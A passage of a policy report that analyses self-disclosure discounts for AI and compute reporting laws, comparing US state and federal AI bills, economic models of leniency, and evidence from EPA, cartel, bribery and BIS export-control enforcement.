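Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, set stricter conditions for credit. A company had to discover the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and cure it. It also had to be following the NIST framework or a comparable standard, and it carried the burden of proving all this.

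The same act required developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that their system had discriminated. It therefore combined a duty to report with a defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations, and a compute law would need roughly the same combination. The legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, and then took up a narrower replacement, so the defense is more useful as a drafting model than as protection a company can rely on.

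### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 contains no cure period and no stated discount for self-disclosure. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A developer that reports its own violation has to hope the attorney general will not sue or will seek a smaller penalty. SB 53 does excuse a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, whether or not the developer later corrects it.

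Outsiders can spot some violations of SB 53 because developers have to publish their safety frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Neither this dispute nor the Amidi case began with a company reporting itself, so they are little evidence of how an enforcer would treat one that did.

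The annual audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 may find violations that a developer hadn't looked for, and its managers will then have to decide whether to tell the state. The attorney general could make that decision easier, even without new legislation, by publishing a policy in advance. The policy could simply state that the office will treat a prompt report of an auditor's finding as a reason not to seek the maximum penalty, without setting a formula.

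### A federal bill with a daily minimum

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much harsher. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and provide information about those systems on request. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

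Because this is a minimum, the government couldn't halve it for a company that disclosed its own violation. The developer would still save money by coming forward early, because the daily penalties would stop sooner. A seven-month violation would cost at least $214 million, while one that the developer ended after 30 days would cost at least $30 million.

This gives a developer a strong reason to act in the first week. The incentive is weaker for a developer that discovers an old mistake. If an engineer finds a violation that is already seven months old, the company owes $214 million as soon as it comes forward, so managers may decide to stay silent and risk being caught. A bill with daily penalties needs to either reduce them for self-disclosure or start counting days when the company discovers the mistake.

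### The rules compared

The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315 and the Senate bill. It shows Colorado's defense as the legislature passed it in 2024.

| Rule | Trigger | What earns credit | Size of credit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US outbound investment rule | Missed or inaccurate notice, or a banned deal | Prompt self-disclosure; compliance resources. A required filing alone generally doesn't count | Not set | Treasury |
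| BIS chip rule, November 2026 | Missed report on exempt chips | Self-disclosure under the general BIS procedure | Often no fine if minor; otherwise the ceiling on the base penalty is halved | BIS |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Missed compute notification, among other breaches by model developers | Code-of-practice commitments | Not set | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Breaches of other duties, such as those for high-risk systems | Notifying the authority; cooperation; limiting the harm | Not set | National authorities |
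| Texas AI law | Banned uses of AI | Cure within 60 days of notice, or discovery through testing, feedback or qualifying internal review | No penalty | Attorney general, then a court |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Breaches of duties meant to prevent discrimination by AI | Discovery and cure, plus compliance with a recognized framework | Full defense | Attorney general, then a court |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Missing safety documents or incident reports, among other breaches | Nothing stated for self-disclosure | At the enforcer's discretion | Attorney general, then a court |

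## When does a discount bring disclosures, and when does it make violations cheaper?

A company that discovers its own violation can disclose it and pay a reduced fine, or stay silent and risk the full one. Let F be the fine if the agency finds the violation without the company's help, p the detection probability and d the discount for disclosing. Let c be the other costs of coming forward, such as legal fees. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

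(1 − d)F + c < pF

The left side is what the company is certain to pay if it discloses, and the right side is the expected fine, which is what it would pay on average if it stayed silent.

If c is zero, F cancels out, and the company discloses if p is greater than 1 − d. A 50 percent discount therefore brings disclosure only if the agency would find the violation more than half the time. Doubling every fine doesn't help, because it doubles both the discounted fine and the expected fine for not disclosing.

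Suppose the fine is $100 million and the agency finds 20 percent of violations, so staying silent costs a company $20 million on average. With a 50 percent discount, disclosing costs $50 million, so the company stays silent. With an 80 percent discount, disclosing also costs $20 million, so the company is indifferent between the two, and a violation costs as much as it would with no discount. With a 95 percent discount, the company discloses and pays $5 million. The agency learns about the violation, but the discount has cut the expected cost of committing one from $20 million to $5 million.

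The other costs of disclosing raise the discount the agency has to offer. If coming forward costs the company an extra $3 million, it needs a discount of 83 percent to be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The larger discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because the company still loses $20 million in total. Only costs that disclosure adds should count in c. If the company would have to hire the same lawyers after getting caught, it can leave out a share of their fees equal to its chance of getting caught.

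OFAC also gives credit to companies that cooperate after getting caught, so detection must be more likely for disclosure to save a company money. A company that disclosed a willful violation and got no further reduction would pay 50 percent of the base penalty for certain. If it stayed silent, it might pay as little as 60 percent, and only if caught. At 60 percent, disclosure would lower the expected penalty only if OFAC caught more than five in six violations.

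### Matching the discount to the chance of detection

The standard argument for these discounts comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994). *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* proposed setting the fine for a disclosed violation equal to the expected fine for an undisclosed one, or just below it to make disclosing cheaper. In the example, that is $20 million or slightly less. The discount is then 1 − p, so an agency that catches few violators has to offer a large discount.

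Deterrence stays the same because a company thinking of breaking the rule expects to lose $20 million either way. But the agency saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. Suppose 100 companies could have broken a rule, 20 of them did, and the agency checks a fifth of the companies at random. Without disclosures, it does 20 checks and finds about four violations. If all 20 violators come forward, it needs only 16 checks to give each of the other 80 companies the same chance of being checked.

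Four fewer checks is a modest saving. For a reporting law, the larger gain is that the agency learns about 20 violations instead of four. That knowledge has no value in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because the harm is the same whether or not anyone reports it. The model therefore probably understates the case for disclosure when a rule's whole purpose is to inform the government.

They found a second advantage if violators dislike risk. A company might prefer paying $25 million for certain to a 20 percent chance of paying $100 million. The agency could then charge $25 million for a disclosed violation and still get the disclosure, without changing deterrence.

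Disclosure doesn't always save the agency money. The agency has to pay to process every disclosure, including those from companies it would never have checked. At a detection probability of 20 percent, disclosure saves money only if a check costs more than four times as much as processing a disclosure. Auditing a developer's compute logs would almost certainly cost more than that. Disclosure may also save nothing if the agency watches everyone at once, as a police officer does at the roadside. For example, monitoring the power use of every large data center would cost about the same however many developers disclosed violations.

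Kaplow and Shavell also considered violators who might admit to a small offense to hide a large one. Their solution is to check most often the companies that report no violation, less often those that admit a minor one, and never those that admit the worst one. A developer that discloses an unreported run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could still be hiding one of 5 × 10^26, so the agency should still consider investigating it.

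They thought the rewards for confessing were often too small in practice, given how many violators escape punishment. The usual American discount of 50 percent is also too small unless detection is much more likely than it appears to be for compute.

### Charging more for silence

An agency can also encourage disclosure by raising the fine for companies that knowingly stay silent. Suppose the fine is $100 million for a violation the company overlooked and $300 million for one it concealed. A company that discloses with a 50 percent discount pays $50 million. A company that stays silent expects to pay $300 million times p, the probability that the agency detects the violation, so disclosure is cheaper once p exceeds one sixth.

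At a detection probability of 20 percent, staying silent would now cost the company $60 million on average, so it discloses and pays $50 million instead. The expected cost of a knowing violation therefore rises from $20 million to $50 million. The 95 percent discount also led the company to disclose, but it cut the expected cost to $5 million.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) worked out how far apart the two fines should be. A company that monitors its staff properly and reports what it finds should still pay a residual fine, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, because otherwise it would not bear the full cost of the harm its business does. A company that fails in these duties should pay at least the residual fine divided by g, the chance that the government finds a violation the company already knows about.

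In their example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the government finds one violation in five. With good monitoring, three break the law, and the government finds half the violations. If each violation does $10 million of harm, the residual fine is $20 million. If g is 80 percent, the higher fine has to be at least $25 million to make the company report. It also has to make monitoring worthwhile, which takes at least $32 million if monitoring costs $2 million. If g were 20 percent, the fine would have to be $100 million.

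A discount doesn't necessarily make violations too cheap. A fine of $20 million is a 37.5 percent discount from $32 million, but it still covers the harm. If an agency starts from a fine well below the harm, however, the fine is too low even before the agency halves it. BIS's formula could easily produce such a low starting fine for a late compute report.

A company deciding whether to confess is concerned with g, which is probably higher than the chance of finding a violation that nobody at the company noticed. Once an engineer has emailed a manager about a missed report, there is a document to find and at least two people who could talk. If ten employees know about a hidden run and each has an independent 3 percent chance of telling the government within a year, the chance that at least one of them will is about 26 percent.

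The agency also has to prove that the company knew of the violation. In the example with the tripled fine, suppose the agency finds 20 percent of violations but can prove knowledge in only half of those cases. The company then expects to pay $40 million if it stays silent, less than the $50 million it would pay if it disclosed. For disclosure to cost less than silence, the agency would have to prove knowledge in more than three quarters of the cases it finds. A law that required developers to keep compute logs and a record of who had read them would make knowledge easier to prove.

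BIS already raises penalties for deliberate silence, but it hasn't said by how much. Under its ordinary ceilings, disclosing a careless $10 million sale pays if p is above 50 percent. If deliberate silence raised the penalty to the statutory maximum, disclosure would pay if p were above 25 percent. Companies can't count on that increase, so the true threshold is somewhere between the two.

### Companies that have to look first

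A heavy fine for concealment can discourage a company from checking for violations. In the example with the tripled fine, a company that discovers its violation discloses it and pays $50 million. A company that never checks faces a 20 percent chance of the ordinary $100 million fine, so it pays $20 million on average. Finding the violation therefore raises the company's expected payment by $30 million. Arlen's worry about compliance programs applies here too, even if checking doesn't help the agency.

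The table compares five designs, assuming a 20 percent chance of detection and no other costs of disclosing. The third column shows the minimum chance of detection at which disclosure pays.

| Fine if the company discloses | Fine if it conceals | Disclosure pays if p is above | Expected cost if the company knows | Expected cost if it never looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100 million | 50% | $20 million (stays silent) | $20 million |
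| $20 million | $100 million | 20% | $20 million (indifferent) | $20 million |
| $5 million | $100 million | 5% | $5 million (discloses) | $20 million |
| $50 million | $300 million | 17% | $50 million (discloses) | $20 million |
| $20 million | $300 million | 7% | $20 million (discloses) | $20 million |

The last design combines Kaplow and Shavell's discount with a higher fine for concealment, and it looks like the best of the five. A company that looks for violations is no worse off than one that doesn't, and one that finds a violation has a clear reason to report it. The agency can be badly wrong about p and still get disclosures. If the true figure were 10 percent, a company hiding a violation would expect to pay $30 million, against $20 million for disclosing it. But a company that never looked would expect to pay only $10 million, so companies would again have some reason not to check.

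Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that don't know whether they are breaking the law until they investigate. Like Arlen, they found that companies investigate too little if the fine is the same for everyone, because investigating also makes a violation easier for the government to find.

Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm, and the agency finds it 30 percent of the time if the company has investigated but 15 percent if it hasn't. The agency could charge $10 million for a violation the company discloses and about $67 million for one the agency finds itself. A company that commits the violation but doesn't investigate then expects to pay $10 million. One that investigates and finds the violation can pay $10 million by disclosing it, or about $20 million on average by hiding it. The discount for disclosure is 85 percent, or 1 − p, where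 p is the 15 percent chance that the agency finds the violation when the company hasn't investigated.

This removes the penalty for searching for problems, but in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model a company searches because some of the problems it finds are cheap to fix. A developer that discovers a missed compute report can still file it, but the report will be late. A compute regime would have to give developers another reason to search early, such as a lower fine for a shorter delay.

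They also proposed using the way the agency caught a company as evidence of whether the company had investigated. In their example, a revealing document helps expose 70 percent of the violations that the agency finds at companies that investigated, against 20 percent at companies that didn't. With the same detection rates, the agency could charge about $13 million if it found such a document and $80 million if it didn't. Both kinds of company would then expect to pay $10 million.

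BIS would treat some of those documents the opposite way. Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal, an internal memo about an unreported training run would lower the fine because it shows that the company checked for violations. Under BIS's rule, the memo could raise the fine because it shows that the company knew about the violation and didn't report it. BIS's approach suits compute reporting better, since the government gains nothing from an internal search if it never learns the results. But BIS could adopt part of the proposal by reducing the fine when the company's own routine logs reveal a missed report that nobody had noticed.

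Pfaff and Sanchirico were also skeptical about how much disclosure saves an agency. The agency has to keep its investigators even if every company confesses, or the threat behind the discount disappears. It also has to keep checking the companies that never looked for violations and so have nothing to disclose.

### When breaking the rule is profitable

Discounts affect planned violations differently from those a company discovers afterward. Suppose a developer could gain $12 million by hiding a training run, perhaps because it could launch the model without waiting for the government's questions. A $100 million fine with a 20 percent chance of being caught would deter it, because the expected fine is $20 million. But with a 95 percent discount for disclosure, it could hide the run, launch the model, confess, pay $5 million and keep $7 million. If the fine were instead $50 million with disclosure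 and $300 million for concealment, the developer would expect to lose money by hiding the run, whether or not it confessed.

A company that discovers an honest mistake has no such plan, but a generous discount still reduces what it will spend on avoiding mistakes. Suppose a $2 million compute meter would cut the chance of missing a report from 30 percent a year to 5 percent. If a missed report costs $20 million on average, the meter saves $5 million a year and is worth buying. If a 95 percent discount on the penalty lowers that average cost to $5 million, the meter saves only $1.25 million a year, and the company does without it.

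Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* models deliberate and inadvertent violations together. The reward for disclosure is gentler future enforcement instead of a smaller fine. In the model, this reward increases auditing and the disclosure of inadvertent violations. It can also encourage deliberate compliance, but under reasonable conditions some companies would substitute self-policing for it.

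Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue more forcefully against discounts in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*. They assume that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable. If a company has only one chance to break the law, a discount for self-reporting never reduces the harm and may increase it. Either the discount is too small to matter, or it makes the violation cheaper and the company commits a bigger one.

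The effect is less clear if the company can break the law repeatedly, because confessing also ends the misconduct. In the paper's main example, the fine equals two thirds of the illegal profit, and the agency has a 40 percent chance of catching the company in each period. With a 50 percent discount, the company breaks the law for two periods and then confesses, unless the agency catches it first. It also does more harm in each period, because the discount makes the misconduct more profitable. The paper's figures for total expected harm are as follows.

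| Share of illegal profit the fine takes | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

When the fine takes two thirds of the profit, a 90 percent discount increases the harm by almost half. When fines are very low, discounts help slightly, but raising the fine helps far more, so Admati and colleagues conclude that the agency should then raise its fines instead of offering discounts.

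This contradicts Kaplow and Shavell less than it seems to. If the fine for a disclosed violation exactly equals the expected fine for an undisclosed one, a one-off violation costs the same as before, and the agency still saves on investigations. Admati and colleagues accept that such savings count, but they leave them out of their model and warn that extra harm could outweigh them. In practice, they and Kaplow and Shavell disagree about whether an agency can set the discount accurately enough. Admati and colleagues' pessimism seems justified for compute, where there is almost no enforcement record to go on.

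But their model leaves out accidental violations and higher fines for concealment, both of which matter for compute reporting. In the model, a company that stays silent pays the same fine whether or not it had a chance to confess, and it breaks the law on purpose and for profit. A developer whose engineer forgot to count a rented cluster isn't choosing how much harm to do, and a discount mainly affects how careful it is. Their results are a good reason to give less credit for planned violations, but a weaker reason to give none for miscounts.

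### What changes for compute reports

The chance of detecting unreported compute probably varies too much for one discount to suit every developer. Suppose the agency would find an unreported flagship model 60 percent of the time and an unreported model used only in-house 5 percent of the time, and the fine for each is $100 million. With a 50 percent discount, the flagship's developer would disclose, because it would pay $50 million instead of an expected $60 million. The in-house model's developer would stay silent, because its expected fine is only $5 million. The agency would therefore give up $10 million on average to learn about the model it was more likely to find anyway.

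The agency would have to offer a 95 percent discount just to make the second developer indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, and that would cut the first developer's expected cost from $60 million to $5 million. The agency could instead keep the 50 percent discount and charge more than ten times the ordinary fine for concealment, or over $1 billion, but few legislatures would allow that for a missing report. Some developers with well-hidden runs will therefore stay silent under any politically realistic penalty, unless the agency gets better at finding those runs.

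The agency would also have trouble estimating p, because it can't count the violations it never finds. It could audit developers at random and see how many violations its ordinary methods had missed. But with so few developers above the threshold, a reliable estimate would take years.

The probability of detection can also change suddenly. A developer might be confident that nobody will find its hidden run, then become much less confident when a journalist calls. With a fixed discount, it can wait until then to disclose. If the agency eventually finds 20 percent of hidden runs, and the developer gets enough warning in half of those cases to disclose first, a 50 percent discount on a $100 million fine lowers its expected fine from $20 million to $15 million. The agency then receives disclosures only about runs it would have found anyway. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discount should shrink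 as the government gathers evidence. DOJ's refusal to count disclosures made under an imminent threat of exposure has a similar effect, if prosecutors can tell when the company learned of the threat.

A modest discount can be enough to bring a disclosure when a second party knows about the violation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier 2018) found that when groups break the law together, giving more credit to those who report earlier leads to faster detection and stronger deterrence. Suppose a developer and a cloud provider have both helped to hide a run, and only the first to confess gets a 50 percent discount on a $100 million fine. The developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the provider will confess. If the provider doesn't, the agency still has a 20 percent chance of finding the run. Staying silent then costs the developer $52 million on average,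 and confessing immediately costs $50 million.

That result would reverse if a compute agency copied OFAC's rule on third-party reports and the provider had to report the run. With the same 40 percent chance that the provider files, which would cancel the discount, disclosing first would cost $70 million on average, and silence would still cost $52 million. A timing rule like BIS's would preserve the incentive to disclose before the provider files.

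The value of a report also depends on when it arrives. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, pointed out that companies that hide a violation clean up only if the government catches them. Self-reporting therefore has an extra benefit where early repairs prevent harm, and an agency might accept somewhat weaker deterrence to get it. If a developer discloses a training run before it releases the model, officials can still ask for safety tests or better protection of the weights. A factory can often clean up a spill months later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has been able to download them, so a report after that point is useful mainly as a record.

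The fine for a disclosed violation should therefore rise with the delay. If staying silent costs a developer $20 million on average, the agency could charge $6 million for a missed report disclosed immediately after the deadline and add $2 million a month until the fine reached $20 million after seven months. Disclosing would be cheaper than silence until then. A developer that planned to miss the deadline and confess the next day would pay only $6 million, but the government would have lost very little time.

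## Have self-disclosure programs worked where they have been tried?

Programs that reward self-disclosure usually bring in more disclosures. It is harder to tell whether they also reduce violations, because nobody can count the violations that stay hidden. The best evidence that they do comes from price-fixing cartels, whose members worry that one of the others will confess first. Export control is much closer to compute reporting, but the evidence there is weak, consisting mostly of a few percentages from BIS officials and a handful of settlements that are hard to compare.

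### Factories that reported themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy is probably the most studied self-disclosure program. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short, a legal scholar, and Michael Toffel built a comprehensive data set on the policy to study what led facilities to use it. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

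The EPA got more disclosures from plants it had been inspecting. This doesn't show whether those plants complied more, but it fits the theory that a discount only works if companies think the agency might catch them anyway. Part of the effect may come from how the EPA chooses where to inspect, since plants that look suspicious probably have more to disclose. Even so, the finding should worry a compute agency that hopes a discount will save it the cost of audits.

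In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found that the disclosing plants, which had committed to policing themselves, went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average. Regulators also scrutinized these plants less. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean compliance records, but no evidence of either among those with worse records. In the version published in 2011, they concluded that disclosers had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and so had earned the leniency they received.

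These papers measure whether companies behave better afterward, which is what a regulator cares about most. They can't fully separate the program's effect from that of other changes, such as a new plant manager who both discloses old violations and fixes the equipment. The split by compliance record is also hard to apply to compute. When a reporting duty is new, no developer has a record under it, so an agency can't tell which disclosers deserve less scrutiny. It could look at a developer's history under export controls or privacy law, but that's a poor substitute.

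Short and Toffel also studied hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to learn what made companies keep their promises to police themselves. According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short concluded that monitoring companies works better than threatening them with sanctions. Plants under heavy surveillance were more likely to follow through, while plants that had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to.

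This finding is in tension with the earlier one. Enforcement pressure brings in disclosures, but a company that discloses because it feels pressured may not change much afterward. The disclosure is still valuable to a compute agency, even if the company's attitude doesn't improve, because the government learns about a training run. But the agency shouldn't assume that a developer that disclosed one missed report will file the next one on time.

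Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose theory of self-auditing appears above, found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies mostly disclosed minor violations to the EPA, many of them failures of reporting or record-keeping. One explanation is that disclosing a serious violation wasn't worthwhile, since it could bring heavy cleanup costs and extra attention.

Environmental regulators found this disappointing, because a late form matters less to them than a leaking tank. In a compute regime, though, a late form is the violation the agency most wants to hear about. The EPA's experience suggests that developers would disclose honest miscounts fairly readily, but it gives much less reason to expect that a developer that hid a run on purpose would confess.

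The EPA also regulates many thousands of plants and inspects some of them every year, so each manager has seen or heard of an inspection. Only a handful of companies would exceed a compute threshold, and no agency has a routine for inspecting their training logs.

### Cartels that raced to confess

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978. The first version left a lot to prosecutors' discretion and drew about one application a year. In August 1993, the division made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. It also extended the protection to that company's cooperating employees and allowed leniency even after an investigation had started. Applications rose to more than one a month.

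That is a large increase in disclosure, but it doesn't show that there were fewer cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller tried to find out whether there were, using all federal cartel charges over the 20 years starting in 1985. He couldn't count the hidden cartels, so he used the timing of discoveries to infer whether their number had fallen.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 cartels exist, 10 new ones form each year, and the government catches 10 a year. Leniency then helps the government catch 16 in the first year. Discoveries later fall because fewer cartels are left to find. If 10 new cartels still form every year and each lasts until the government catches it, discoveries will drift back toward 10. They can settle below 10 only if fewer new cartels form.

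Cartel discoveries rose around the time of the 1993 leniency program and then fell below their earlier level. Miller estimated that leniency raised the government's cartel detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent. If those estimates are roughly right, this is the best result for any disclosure program.

Miller's evidence calls for caution because it comes from one policy change in one country, and a fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better. The first European leniency program, which began in 1996, had less impressive results. In *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009), Steffen Brenner found that the program brought in more information and shortened investigations, but he saw no clear sign that it deterred cartels in the short run. This may be partly because the European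 Commission kept more discretion over the size of the reward than American prosecutors did.

The cartel results are the most convincing evidence for leniency and also the hardest to apply to compute reporting. A cartel has at least two companies, and each holds evidence against the others. Only the first to confess gets full protection, so a member that waits may lose it to a rival. Executives can go to prison, which gives them a personal reason to confess. Confessing first also removes the whole fine rather than half of it.

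Cartel members have a reason to confess before their partners do, but a developer that hides a training run on its own cluster has no partner who might confess first. Cartels are also always deliberate, whereas a developer may fail to report compute because an engineer forgot a rented cluster. A program that deters price fixing can't prevent that kind of mistake.

Even in antitrust, the incentive is fragile. The OECD, which collects figures from competition authorities around the world, found that leniency applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020. Lawyers often blame damages suits by the cartel's customers, which leniency does little to prevent in many countries. These suits are the "other costs of coming forward" in the formula above, and they can cancel out a generous discount. A developer that disclosed a hidden run might face similar costs, such as shareholder lawsuits.

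### Bribery and securities cases

Companies in foreign-bribery cases resemble AI developers more closely than factories or cartel members do. Most are large and have good lawyers, and their boards decide whether to disclose. Prosecutors also handle few enough cases to negotiate each one separately.

In April 2016, the Justice Department's foreign-bribery unit began a pilot program that offered companies that disclosed violations up to half off their fines and possibly no prosecution. Over the next 18 months, the unit received 30 voluntary disclosures, compared with 18 in the previous 18 months. The department then made the program permanent and more generous. The increase is encouraging, but twelve extra disclosures could have many causes, and the count doesn't measure how much bribery took place.

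Armstrong Teasdale's *Implementation of Department of Justice's Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* reports that in May 2023 Kenneth Polite, then head of DOJ's Criminal Division, noted another increase in self-disclosures. The law firm thought companies were probably coming forward because they could see others benefiting. In December 2022, for example, DOJ had declined to prosecute Safran, a French aerospace company. If the firm is right, a new compute reporting regime would start at a disadvantage, because a cautious board would have no earlier cases to look at.

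Other researchers have asked only whether companies that come forward pay less, and their findings are mixed. Rebecca Files, in *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012), studied companies that had restated their accounts. Companies that cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were more likely to be sanctioned, perhaps because they helped the SEC build a case. But the SEC seemed to reward both cooperation and forthright disclosure with lower monetary penalties.

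Bruce Hinchey found worse results for foreign bribery in *Punishing the Penitent* (2011). He compared companies' fines with the bribes they had paid, and those that disclosed voluntarily were fined more per dollar of bribes than those that didn't.

Hinchey's comparison doesn't prove that disclosure backfired. Companies that DOJ declined to charge paid no fine, so the most successful disclosures were missing from his sample. A company that investigates itself thoroughly may also uncover worse conduct than prosecutors would have found, and the size of the bribes is only a partial measure of how serious a case is. But a general counsel reading those figures in 2011 could reasonably have advised a board not to disclose. Companies' beliefs about the discount matter as much as its actual size, and they form those beliefs from the cases they can see.

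### How often exporters pay after disclosing

BIS has occasionally published the outcomes of the self-disclosures it receives. Of those it received and resolved in fiscal 2005, 55 percent involved no violation and 42 percent ended with a warning letter, according to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. For fiscal 2006, BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases* records only those two outcomes.

A decade later, BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2016) reported that an average of 3 percent of self-disclosures had led to a civil penalty over the previous several years. The agency didn't expect that rate to change much. Winston & Strawn's *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS Emphasizes Voluntary Disclosures* (2016) reported the figure as "less than 3%".

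The risk of a penalty is a little higher for companies that actually broke the rules than for all companies that made disclosures. In fiscal 2005, more than half the disclosures involved no violation, and up to about one in fifteen of the rest may have led to a penalty.

A low penalty rate also doesn't show that disclosing lowered anyone's penalty. Many of these companies had made small mistakes, and BIS would probably have sent them a warning letter however it learned of the problem. One practitioner told Export Compliance Daily (*BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain*, 2024) that BIS agents are looking for other kinds of cases and want to clear most disclosures quickly.

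In the same article, another practitioner advised companies not to rush to disclose everything, because BIS hadn't made clear which violations it considers minor. That classification can decide whether a company gets a private letter or a public fine. A compute agency could remove much of that doubt, because it would deal with only a few kinds of violation. It could announce, for example, that it would treat a first missed report as minor if the run exceeded the threshold by less than 25% and the developer disclosed it within 60 days.

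### Did BIS's new policies bring more disclosures?

In June 2022, BIS introduced the fast track for minor disclosures, and in April 2023 it began to count deliberate nondisclosure against companies. Officials' later accounts of the results seem to conflict.

When BIS announced its second policy change, it had seen no material increase or decrease in the number of disclosures since the first, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. But nine months later, Matthew Axelrod, who then headed export enforcement, said in a speech that BIS had received nearly 80 percent more disclosures of potentially serious violations in fiscal 2023 than in the year before, according to NYU's *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*. In September 2024, BIS reported in *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*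 that significant disclosures had risen by nearly 30 percent in the twelve months after it announced its new policies, compared with the twelve months before.

All three statements could be true. The first was about all disclosures, and the other two were only about serious ones. If BIS received 100 disclosures in a year and 10 were serious, an 80 percent rise in serious ones would add only 8 to the total, which an official could fairly call immaterial. The 30 percent and 80 percent figures presumably cover different months. The officials gave percentages without counts, which makes the increases hard to judge, since a rise from 10 to 18 would be much less impressive than one from 200 to 360.

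Even a real increase might have little to do with the policies. Fiscal 2023 began on October 1, 2022. Six days later, BIS announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China, and over the year it issued 15 rules against Russia, Belarus and Iran, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. With more rules in force, companies would have had more violations to disclose even if they were no more willing to disclose them. The policy on deliberate silence was in force for less than six months of that year.

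The 80 percent figure may also reflect how BIS sorted disclosures. BIS began processing minor and serious disclosures separately only in June 2022, so the baseline depends on how it classified earlier ones.

Companies' disclosures about violations by others also rose by 33 percent in fiscal 2023, according to The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*. A company that reports a competitor to BIS earns credit it can use in a later case of its own, even an unrelated one. Similar credit could be useful in enforcing compute reporting, because researchers move between a few rival companies and often know roughly what their former employers are training. It would also give a developer acting alone some of the worry cartel members have that a rival will report them.

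### What the latest annual figures show

In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, imposed $108.1 million in civil penalties and sent 455 warning letters, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2023, it completed 147 actions, imposed $303.4 million and sent 515 letters. These totals don't separate cases that began with a disclosure from those BIS found itself, so they can't show whether the self-disclosure program is growing.

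The totals are also less informative than they look. Many of the 53 actions were orders against Russian airlines or bans on people with criminal convictions. The whole $108.1 million came from ten settlements, and the chip-design software maker Cadence accounted for 88 percent of it. Seagate's $300 million penalty made up almost all of the fiscal 2023 figure. Penalties may triple in a year only because BIS closed one large case.

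OFAC's penalty totals vary widely from year to year for the same reason. Its 12 enforcement actions in 2024 totaled about $48.8 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *Economic Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Developments*. Its 2023 penalties totaled $1.5 billion, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Individual sanctions settlements can make disclosure look more valuable than it is. In 2025, the online broker Interactive Brokers settled with OFAC for about $11.8 million, when the maximum penalty could have exceeded $5 billion, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025). The company had disclosed the violations and cooperated extensively. But OFAC also decided that the case wasn't egregious, and in such cases it doesn't start from the statutory maximum even when it finds the violations itself. Most of the difference between the maximum and the settlement was therefore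 not due to the disclosure.

Britain publishes more useful figures on how its sanctions cases begin. Its sanctions office opened 394 new cases in 2024–25, of which 180 did not come from a self-report, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *United Kingdom* (2025), so up to 214, or 54 percent, did. The office imposed only two fines that year. Financial services produced the most cases, and British financial firms must by law report certain sanctions breaches, so not all of the self-reports were voluntary in the ordinary sense. Still, if BIS published the same split every year, outsiders could at least tell whether disclosures were becoming a larger share of its cases.

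### Recent BIS settlements

The table shows seven cases and the penalty in each as a share of the goods' value. Most involved buyers on BIS's Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters can't supply without a license. SMIC, which appears twice, is China's largest chipmaker.

| Company and year of settlement | Conduct | Value | Penalty | Share of value | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
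| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | 74 shipments of silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% | Yes |
| Integra, 2024 | Transistors sold to Russian users through distributors | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, of which $1.5 million suspended | 49% | Yes |
| Exyte, 2026 | Parts transferred within China to an SMIC plant | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | Yes |
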